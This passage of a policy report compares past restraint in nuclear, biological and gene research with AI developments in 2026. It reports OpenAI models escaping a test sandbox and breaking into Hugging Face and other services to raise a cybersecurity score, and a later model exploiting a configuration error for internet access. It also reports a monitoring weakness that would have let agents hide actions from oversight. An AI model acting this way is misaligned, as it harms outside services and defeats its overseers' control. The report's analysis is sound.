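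The dates help show whether the companies held back because they had come to see AI itself as the main danger or because they were reacting to accidents. In the first case, we would expect some restraint before anything went wrong. In the second, we would expect pauses to follow accidents and end once engineers had fixed the fault.

| Date in 2026 | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Words | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
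| July | Incident | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face and other outside services |
| July and August | Act | OpenAI restricts what its models can do in research, then pauses some training for two weeks |
| 28 July | Words | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| September | Words | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for slower development |
| September | Incident | An OpenAI research model gains limited access to the internet |
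| September | Act | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October |
| September | Words | Six chief executives sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| 25 September | Words | The White House announces an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China |
| 16 November | Act | The United States tightens its controls on AI chips |
| 20 November | Words | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with China |

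### Calls to slow down

Anthropic was the first leading developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In April it had revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

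"Pacing the Frontier" came nearly eight weeks later. Its signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. It asked only that the American government back international work on the technical tools and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and did not ask any company to slow down.

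The statement asked for less than the 2023 pause letter and attracted more powerful people. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later. Some wanted more than that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

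OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the statement's wording. He told reporters the next day that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development.

The signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would keep racing even if its rivals paused. It could also be an assurance game, in which each company would pause if it could verify that its rivals were pausing too. Companies in either situation have reason to ask for verification and common rules, because even a company that would cheat on a voluntary pause might want a compulsory one if it would be better off with everyone stopped. A signature on this statement therefore does not show how much a company would give up.

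Amodei's call in September went further because he wanted development to slow. Russell compared this call to track marshals waving a flag. Other AI leaders responded that governments around the world could play a crucial role in supervising development. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it was unclear what that role would look like or how much oversight the companies would accept.

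### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable research prototype.

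Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. Axios named a second victim, Modal Labs, in late July, and by 18 August the known victims were Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The break-in fits this report's definition of a warning shot. The harm was limited, but a leading developer had lost control of its models and did not know for days. The break-in was also hard to dismiss as speculation because the victim had found the evidence first.

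In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI contained it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face break-in, and that by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The number of organizations the agents broke into may differ.

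### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI explained its first round of restrictions on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The word "pause" referred to several different things.

| What OpenAI stopped | How long |
|---|---|
| Research use of its frontier models in runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Restored in stages, after a check of each workload |
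| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Work on a coming model, Astra, that did not meet new security rules | Until engineers moved it to safer systems |
| Training of its most capable models, after the September incident | Until 1 October |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. The model can learn that breaking the rules raises its score.

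The September pause was the broadest, but it lasted less than a month. OpenAI blocked internet access during the pause and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new restrictions. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a common data compression tool, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in its defences before training resumed.

OpenAI also shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers notice a cancelled release more than a training pause, but a company can keep using and improving a model it has not released.

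Some of the changes made in August were meant to last. OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Before the break-in, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. If the new system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

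That makes a pause an ordinary operating rule, with a trigger and a deadline, but the rule only works if the monitoring does. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators help companies see whether their rivals are keeping to a slower pace. In this review, they found weaknesses that OpenAI might have missed.

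### Why OpenAI paused

Anthropic's June call came before the July disclosure, so the break-in cannot have prompted it. The call did not itself slow anything down, and both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. On that evidence, warnings influenced what people said, but at least one company changed its behavior in response to accidents.

The accidents were small compared with the "Chernobyl-scale disaster" that the executive told Russell governments would wait for. Nobody is known to have died, and the victim contained the intrusion. Still, a company can decide to stop for two weeks much more easily than governments can take the action the executive had in mind.

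OpenAI also cited a future danger. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its safety policy, and on 7 August it decided to treat the model as Critical. Nolan notes that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. That pledge may have influenced the August decisions along with the break-in. The two reasons emerged within three weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

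There are less flattering explanations. Engineers could hardly keep running models with strong hacking skills on systems that such models had just escaped. Law enforcement already had a report of the attack. The government had also forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 earlier that summer, so the company had good reason to show that it could control its own work before officials imposed controls. The biologists at Asilomar had a similar incentive.

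OpenAI's concern may still have been sincere. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI says that the new security work brought great cost and delay to its research. But the pauses ended when OpenAI judged its defences good enough, and they did not depend on what its rivals did. In the worked example, a state pauses while its rival races only if it fears catastrophe a great deal, because pausing means losing the race. A company that stops part of its training for two weeks loses much less. We can conclude that OpenAI would accept a short delay to repair a serious fault, but not that it would give up its place in the race.

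### What continued

Even in August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, which it said it needed to test its safeguards. It also continued other research and product development. The pauses reached the fourth level of change, what competitors build and how fast, but only in part of one company's work.

Investment made a longer or wider pause harder. Axios calls the construction of data centres and other AI facilities the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. It estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on the story investors tell about AI, and that about a third of American wealth is in those shares. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over a scandal unrelated to any slowdown, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. That loss gives some idea of how markets might react to a long halt in AI development.

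President Trump also wanted construction to continue. On 20 November he urged communities to get money from data centres but not to "shut them off", and announced penalties for American companies that try to build them abroad.

### Whether safety talk protects the leading companies

Critics of the big AI companies have long suspected that warnings of danger help the companies already in the lead. Audits and monitoring are expensive, and a rich company can afford them more easily than a start-up. A slowdown would also tend to preserve the leading companies' advantage.

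Some of what happened in 2026 supports this suspicion. OpenAI helped word the statement that asked governments to develop the tools for a slowdown. A law requiring every developer to match OpenAI's new monitoring would be a heavy burden for smaller ones. The companies also asked for restraint while, as Axios notes, freely downloadable Chinese models were closing the gap with theirs.

The defenders' best reply is that the warnings first came from outside the companies. Academics and others had campaigned for a slowdown for years before executives joined them, and Hugging Face first detected the July attack. The strictest proposals would also hurt the leading companies most. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, which would deprive the largest companies of the product they are spending so much to build. Lawmakers can also exempt smaller developers by writing rules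 that apply only to the most advanced models.

The critics' argument is a sound reason not to let companies draft the rules that govern them. It provides little evidence of how dangerous the models are, since a company can profit from a true warning. Support for rules that would make a company give up its lead would be better evidence of its motives than support for rules in general.

### Washington between accord and race

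In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation. But it is voluntary, so a company can violate it without breaking the law, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The accord therefore belongs with official policy, the second level of change.

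Trump opposed going further with the familiar argument that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead. He also regards AI as driving the stock market. His administration was unwilling to limit AI development as a whole, but that summer it had restricted individual models that alarmed officials, suspending access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and splitting the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Nolan describes these decisions as having few rules and little transparency.

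### The dialogue with China

In July, the United States and China were reportedly planning to discuss AI before President Xi Jinping's visit in September. These would be their first official AI talks under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted talks because China was gaining the upper hand, not because Washington feared the technology. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks, and thought this would only push Chinese companies to become more self-sufficient. A country can easily interpret a competitor's safety-first message as a sign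 that the competitor is losing its advantage.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The next night the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

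Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. After the July break-in, OpenAI did not know for days that its own models were responsible, so a government might also be unable to explain an attack from its territory, even if it wanted to. A channel could still keep such an attack from becoming a military crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds.

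### The November chip restrictions

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting.

The main target was rented computing power. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts renting them to a Chinese company above that limit. Shipments of some advanced chips to Indonesia,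 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because officials feared the chips would end up in China.

Like earlier export controls, the restrictions could slow Chinese development without slowing American development, so they fit a race narrative better than a safety-first one. The timing also had a domestic cause, as members of both parties were demanding tighter control of chip sales.

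Administration officials disagreed about what they wanted from China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips there, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. Commerce issued the rule, but the announcement said it had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign of the split.

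Sales figures also make it harder to describe the US government as either arming China or depriving it of chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips.

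### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. Trump had previously argued that regulation would help China win, so this was a notable change of language. The other accounts of the meeting describe a slightly different agreement.

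| Account | What it says about AI |
|---|---|
| China's official account, 19 November | Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation in several fields, including "super intelligence". |
| Trump, 20 November | He and Xi agreed to "joint guardrails". |
| Bessent, 20 November | The leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. |

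The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention guardrails or military uses of AI. It presents human control as something Xi called for, and the only joint plan it records is for the relationship in general. China had therefore not publicly confirmed the commitments Trump and Bessent described. This doesn't prove they were wrong, because such summaries leave things out.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them. On the day of the meeting, the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had described him as opposed to global rules. The two positions would be consistent if he preferred a deal between two countries to a worldwide one. He was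 also under pressure at home from the election results and a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

Bessent's version is the most specific. It resembles the earlier agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions but covers more kinds of military action. But in the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Bessent also said the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He took the danger of AI seriously, but he saw it as coming from Chinese models and therefore as another reason to race.

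Beijing's public position was more favourable to safety talks, but it did not call for a slowdown. Xi asked for coordination and human control, and nothing in the official account commits China to building less or more slowly. His government was also threatening to retaliate for the chip restrictions. Because China is behind in advanced chips, it has more to gain from talks that might loosen those restrictions than from a pause that would leave the United States ahead. Xi may also sincerely worry about losing control of AI, and his request for safeguards is consistent with both motives.

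### Congress after the midterms

In September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to pass an AI law before the midterm elections had essentially gone. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate, and they take control in January.

In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though voters had shown little sign of deciding earlier elections on AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An earlier AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

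The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, so it cannot show how many people voted out of fear of catastrophe. Many communities object to data centres because of noise, pollution and the cost of electricity. These objections could still slow development, because AI companies need data centres to house their chips. In the 1950s and 1960s, parents who worried about strontium-90 in milk similarly helped to restrict nuclear testing, whether or not they shared the scientists' fear of war.

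Members of Congress have proposed federal safety standards, continuous independent testing of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems. One bill under revision would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which aims to reduce the dangers without giving up American leadership. Members agree less about whether federal law should override state laws, and some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI committee because it would take power from their own committees.

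Trump can veto any of these bills, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Restrictions on chip exports have better prospects. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House have both supported adding them to the annual defence bill, which Congress could pass before the new members arrive. So the first AI legislation after the summer's incidents may be aimed at China.

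Campaigners are trying to make a broader halt politically possible. In the first week of December, the group Irreplaceable launched a campaign to stop all frontier AI development. The campaign has a budget of at least $1 million and is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. His argument concerns American legislation and leaves the campaign open to the objection that the rival would keep going. Randall Forsberg's bilateral freeze was designed to answer that objection.

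## What the cases share and where they differ

The campaigners who called for a halt to frontier AI in December 2026 modeled their campaign on the nuclear freeze. Other precedents would have suggested different tactics. The table compares thirteen cases using the same five questions. The fourth column shows the furthest level that changed in each case, on a scale that runs from what people say to stated policy, then rules, then what competitors build.

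| Case | Who was racing | Who told a safety-first story | Furthest level that changed | When | Other explanations of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | The United States, alone after mid-1942 | A few scientists | Words | Before Hiroshima | War with Japan, worry about the Soviets |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Both superpowers, with the Americans ahead | It played little part | None | No slowdown | Budgets, fear of a later Soviet force |
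| International control, 1945–46 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Scientists, then American officials | Policy | After Hiroshima | Stalin's wish for a bomb |
| Test ban, 1954–63 | Three nuclear powers | Scientists, parents, India | Building (tests in the open air) | After injuries and a near miss | Rivalry with China |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Scientists, Nixon in public | Building (American only) | After a nerve gas accident | Low military value |
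| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Several armies | The Red Cross and campaigners | Building (one American weapon) | Before wide use | Armies kept the lasers they needed |
| Autonomous weapons, 2014–26 | Several armies | Campaigners, most states | Policy | No limits yet | High military value |
| Freeze and missile treaty, 1980–87 | Both superpowers | Western public, Soviet scientists, Gorbachev | Building | After near misses | Soviet economy, two unusual leaders |
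| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Laboratories | The researchers | Building (seven months) | Before any known harm | Reliance on government money |
| Embryo editing, 2015–25 | A few researchers | Leading researchers | Rules | After a breach in 2018 | Little medical benefit |
| Mirror life, 2024–26 | Nobody yet | Researchers | Building (one laboratory's plans) | Before any harm | Little benefit |
| AI, 2023 to early 2026 | Companies and states | Researchers, some executives | Rules, partly reversed | Before any disaster | New governments, commercial pressure |
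| AI since June 2026 | Companies and states | Also staff of leading companies | Building (one company, for weeks) | After a break-in | Security repairs, fear of regulation |

In seven of these cases, someone stopped or delayed building or testing, and none of the seven followed a catastrophe that harmed all the competitors. But rival governments gave up something their armed forces wanted, and kept the agreement for decades, only in the test ban and the 1987 missile treaty.

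Seven conditions might explain why competitors held back in some cases and not in others:

- a modest prize for winning;
- decision-makers who hold the safety-first story themselves;
- rivals who share it and know that the other side does;
- verification that both sides can afford;
- a concrete harm that people can picture;
- a proposal ready for adoption;
- trusted insiders who carry the idea across borders.

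### The prize

A competitor with little to gain from a technology can stop pursuing it without trusting anyone else to stop, as the United States did with biological weapons. But the Soviet government and He Jiankui each wanted gains that others thought were small.

Competitors also held back when the technology was valuable, but they gave up only part of it. Gene splicing was plainly valuable in 1974, and researchers gave up seven months of work on a short list of experiments. Both superpowers relied on nuclear missiles in 1987, and they gave up missiles that carried about 4% of their warheads. No rivals in the thirteen cases jointly and permanently gave up a whole technology that both considered decisive. The cases therefore offer several precedents for a delay or a partial limit on superintelligence work, but none for a permanent ban.

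### What leaders believed

Gorbachev and Paul Berg both feared the technologies they were restraining. Eisenhower and Dulles, however, stopped nuclear tests mainly because testing made the United States look bad, and Nixon gave up germ weapons mainly for strategic reasons. Leaders can therefore restrain a technology without sincerely fearing it. If the AI executives who signed the extinction statement were sincere, fear is not enough to produce restraint either, because they went on building AI.

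In every case of restraint, someone who could stop the work wanted it stopped, for whatever reason. That is almost true by definition, but it shows where some campaigns went wrong. The atomic scientists of 1946 had no influence over Stalin, and the freeze movement could not put pressure on Moscow.

Whether rivals must share the story depends on the prize. The United States gave up germ weapons unilaterally and would have done so whatever the Soviets believed. But when the prize falls between the two thresholds in the worked example, each side needs a reason to expect the other to pause, such as a shared fear. Reagan and Gorbachev gave each other such a reason in their joint statement of 1985, and Gorbachev's test halt made it more believable. The moratorium of 1958 suggests that a shared wish to look peaceful can also provide such a reason, but that moratorium lasted less than three years.

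### Checking on the rival

The best evidence for verification comes from two treaties that bound the same two governments. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, on an enormous scale. Under the missile treaty, which had inspectors at declared sites, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. A change of leader cannot fully explain the difference, because the secret germ programme continued in the late 1980s while Gorbachev's government was scrapping missiles. Missiles are also harder to hide than fermenters, but that is part of what makes verification practical.

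Khrushchev long refused a test ban that needed no inspectors, so a means of verification is not enough to produce an agreement. Governments also sometimes accept limits they cannot verify. During the testing moratorium, they stopped even small underground tests, which neither side could reliably detect. Verification seems closest to necessary when rivals must all give up something valuable for a long time, as they would in an AI slowdown.

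### Harms and proposals

The public is more likely to get involved when people can picture the harm. Parents understood the danger of strontium-90 in milk, and dead sheep in Utah brought television coverage of the Army's weapons programmes. But the biologists of 1974 and the Red Cross doctors acted before the harms they feared had happened on any scale, and the photographs of Hiroshima did not stop the nuclear arms race.

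Governments also tend to respond to a vivid harm with a narrow remedy. They moved nuclear tests underground, where the fallout mostly stayed, and kept building weapons. Campaigners who win support by pointing to one visible harm should expect officials to deal with that harm and possibly nothing else. Tegmark hopes that laws protecting children from chatbots will lead to broader safety tests, but governments might stop at protecting children.

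The existence of a proposal is harder to learn from, since every agreement has a text by the time governments sign it. The informative cases are those in which the proposal came well before the opportunity to adopt it. The limited test ban had been proposed four years before Khrushchev accepted it, and Reagan had offered to cancel the new missiles in Europe six years before the INF Treaty. The Baruch Plan and the freeze resolution were also ready, but both failed, and both would have required far more than the agreements that succeeded.

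### Experts who carried an idea across borders

The strongest case for the influence of insiders is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against incoming missiles. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces it to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognized authority on a subject, shared beliefs about how it works and a common policy aim. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders relied on the experts' theories instead of experience. One theory was that missile defences would make both sides less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences.

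Jerome Wiesner, one of these experts, had been staff director of the government study that warned in 1957 of a missile gap. The study convinced him that the country could not protect its people in a nuclear war as long as the Soviets kept matching its efforts. The American government adopted the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. Adler describes the experts as several factions with common opponents. Some were scientists who preferred disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure.

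If Adler is right, experts can change what rival governments believe without a disaster or much help from the public. Realists would answer that by 1972 each superpower could destroy the other, and that this alone gave them reason to agree. Mutual vulnerability was probably necessary, but it did not determine which weapons governments would limit, and many people would have expected defensive weapons to be the least worth banning.

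The treaty did not stop either side from adding warheads. President George W. Bush eventually abandoned it to allow a limited missile defence, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*.

Insiders' success also depends on the leaders they try to persuade. Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and persuaded neither, while Gorbachev listened to Velikhov. Evangelista, in *The paradox of state strength*, finds that after the Soviet political system opened up in 1989, international disarmament advocates were freer to promote their ideas but less successful in getting them carried out. A closed government gives outsiders few ways to influence it, but its leader can act quickly once he agrees with them.

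### What so few cases can separate

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but there are only thirteen cases. Several of the cases are also connected, since the missile gap fed the build-up that the freeze opposed, and the two AI cases are the same race at different dates.

The conditions also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Between 1985 and 1987, a leader who feared nuclear war came to power in the Soviet Union, scientists gained access to him, the government became willing to accept inspectors, and the economy worsened. Nobody can tell from that case alone which of these conditions were necessary. The same problem applies to the biologists of 1974, who were few, shared a fear and could not get credit for secret work.

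The comparison supports fairly modest conclusions. When a technology is valuable, rivals seem to need a way to check each other's compliance for mutual restraint to last. Vivid harms, ready proposals and trusted go-betweens help, but each was missing or ineffective in at least one case. Restraint is easier when there is little to gain from the technology, and this may be necessary for rivals to give it up completely. We cannot tell how much a shared fear adds once both sides have other reasons to stop.

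### Whether only a disaster changes policy

The biologists paused before any harm, and the American Army cancelled its laser rifle before anyone had used one in a war. So the claim by the executive in Russell's anecdote, that governments would do nothing before a Chernobyl-scale disaster, does not hold as a general rule. A weaker version of the claim is harder to dismiss, because most of the government decisions in the table followed some kind of shock.

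*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews the research on why shocks matter. Much of it builds on the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. The streams usually run separately, but a "policy window" opens when a crisis or an advocate brings them together. The window soon closes, so people who start drafting proposals after a crisis may finish too late.

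Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or suggest future harm, centred on a definable place or group, and officials and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to COVID.

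The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did not meet the last requirement, because Soviet leaders knew the cause and the public did not. Strontium-90 levels rose gradually, so they were closer to what Kingdon called an indicator, a measurement that shows a problem getting worse. The break-in at Hugging Face meets the requirements better than either of these, although it took days to establish whose models were responsible.

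Even an event that fits may not change policy. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. By contrast, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) finds that groups often fight after an event over whether to widen the issue or contain it. A group without an explanation and a remedy is at a disadvantage in that fight.

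According to DeLeo and colleagues, research suggests that a single event tends not to open a window for policy change, and that experience of a problem has to accumulate. This fits the nine years between the Castle Bravo test and the test ban. They also warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned anything, since many laws only send more money to existing programmes, much as the American response to Sputnik did.

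Two cases show why it matters to have a proposal ready. When the Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more interested in a deal, a workable test ban was already available. After Hiroshima, the Americans took seven months to produce a plan for international control. Opinion had begun to turn by then, although Stalin might have rejected an earlier plan too.

The evidence for this part of the theory is less complete than its popularity suggests. Birkland acknowledges in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process* that his original models measured the features of events but not the state of proposals and politics at the time.

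A problem can also get on the agenda without governments adopting a policy to address it. Signé describes newer models in which advocates must first connect a problem to a proposal, then build a majority for the proposal against opponents who may have a veto. The Bletchley summit put extreme risks from AI on governments' agendas, but few binding rules followed.

### Openings after success, and disasters that speed up a race

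Krebs (2015), in *How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall*, analysed a large sample of newspaper editorials to test whether shocking failures discredit dominant stories, as most theories assume. The analysis covered the "Cold War consensus", the American story of a global struggle against communism. Krebs finds that this consensus became dominant only in the 1950s, helped by a frustrating war in Korea, and began to erode before the United States sent large forces to Vietnam in 1965. The Cuban missile crisis, which Americans regarded as a triumph, weakened it. The usual account instead dates the consensus to the late 1940s and attributes its collapse to defeat in Vietnam.

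Krebs explains this through the incentives of politicians. When a war goes badly, the president loses authority and the opposition gains by attacking how he is fighting it. *Tracing the Cold War consensus* describes how conservative Republicans accused Truman during the Korean War of containing communism too inconsistently. They could have argued that Korea was not worth fighting for, but their attack took the Cold War narrative for granted and strengthened it. Success gives a president more authority, which he can use to say something new without looking weak.

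Kennedy's speech at American University came less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and fits this account well. But the crisis was a near miss as well as a success, so the speech also fits the view that fear moved Kennedy. The dates don't show whether the fear or the success mattered more.

Krebs studied wars and diplomatic confrontations, and he says in *Narrating national security* that he tailored the theory to the United States. A looser story need not lead to restraint, since the American missile force kept growing until 1967. The end of the Cold War was a much larger success, yet Homolar (2023), in *How Narrative Politics Shapes American Military Might*, finds that American defence cuts in the 1990s were surprisingly small and short-lived. The nuclear stockpile halved in the same decade, so a government can give up many weapons while spending nearly as much on defence.

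The Korean case is discouraging for anyone waiting for an AI disaster to change minds. A disaster can strengthen the existing story, and it can speed up a race, as Hiroshima sped up the Soviet bomb programme. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had nothing to do with a technology race, but Krebs uses them to show that an event does not determine how people interpret it. Other accounts of the attacks were plausible, and the one that President George W. Bush established helped to make the Iraq War possible.

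Whether an AI disaster would slow the race or speed it up may therefore depend on whom people blamed. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Bessent's argument that American laboratories must stay ahead would probably gain support. An accident with an American model would fit the safety-first narrative better, although the president's opponents could still accuse him of letting the country's programme fall into disorder. People are likely to assign blame quickly, while the technical facts may take weeks to establish.

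### The races nobody counts

Histories of technology tend to focus on what people built. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, instead collects promising technologies that governments or inventors delayed or abandoned. Countries dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

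Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were never built get less attention than those that were. He also thinks people too readily assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, a hindsight bias that also affects judgements about germ weapons and blinding lasers.

Maas's list includes technologies that lost out to cost, bureaucratic feuds or neglect, and these cases provide little evidence about the effect of fearing a catastrophe. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. A longer version of the list has about 160 candidate cases, and he says that many need much further analysis.

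The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and eleven more that seem plausible but that it has not examined.

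Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarizes the three:

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion | Opposition to research from climate scientists and activists |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries | Bans and costly safety rules |
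| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers with COVID | Billions or trillions of dollars, many thousands of lives | Medical ethics and review boards |

These rough estimates suggest that social norms can restrain very valuable technologies. Regulators contributed to this restraint because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom thank them for approving something good. The norms could also be fragile. Geoengineering was nearly taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

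The main weakness, as Korzekwa acknowledges, is that most of the value of these technologies would have gone to society at large, so it is unclear how strongly any one company or government was tempted to pursue them. The three cases also were not races between hostile powers. A country that declines to build a nuclear power station, for example, does not fear conquest by a neighbour that builds one.

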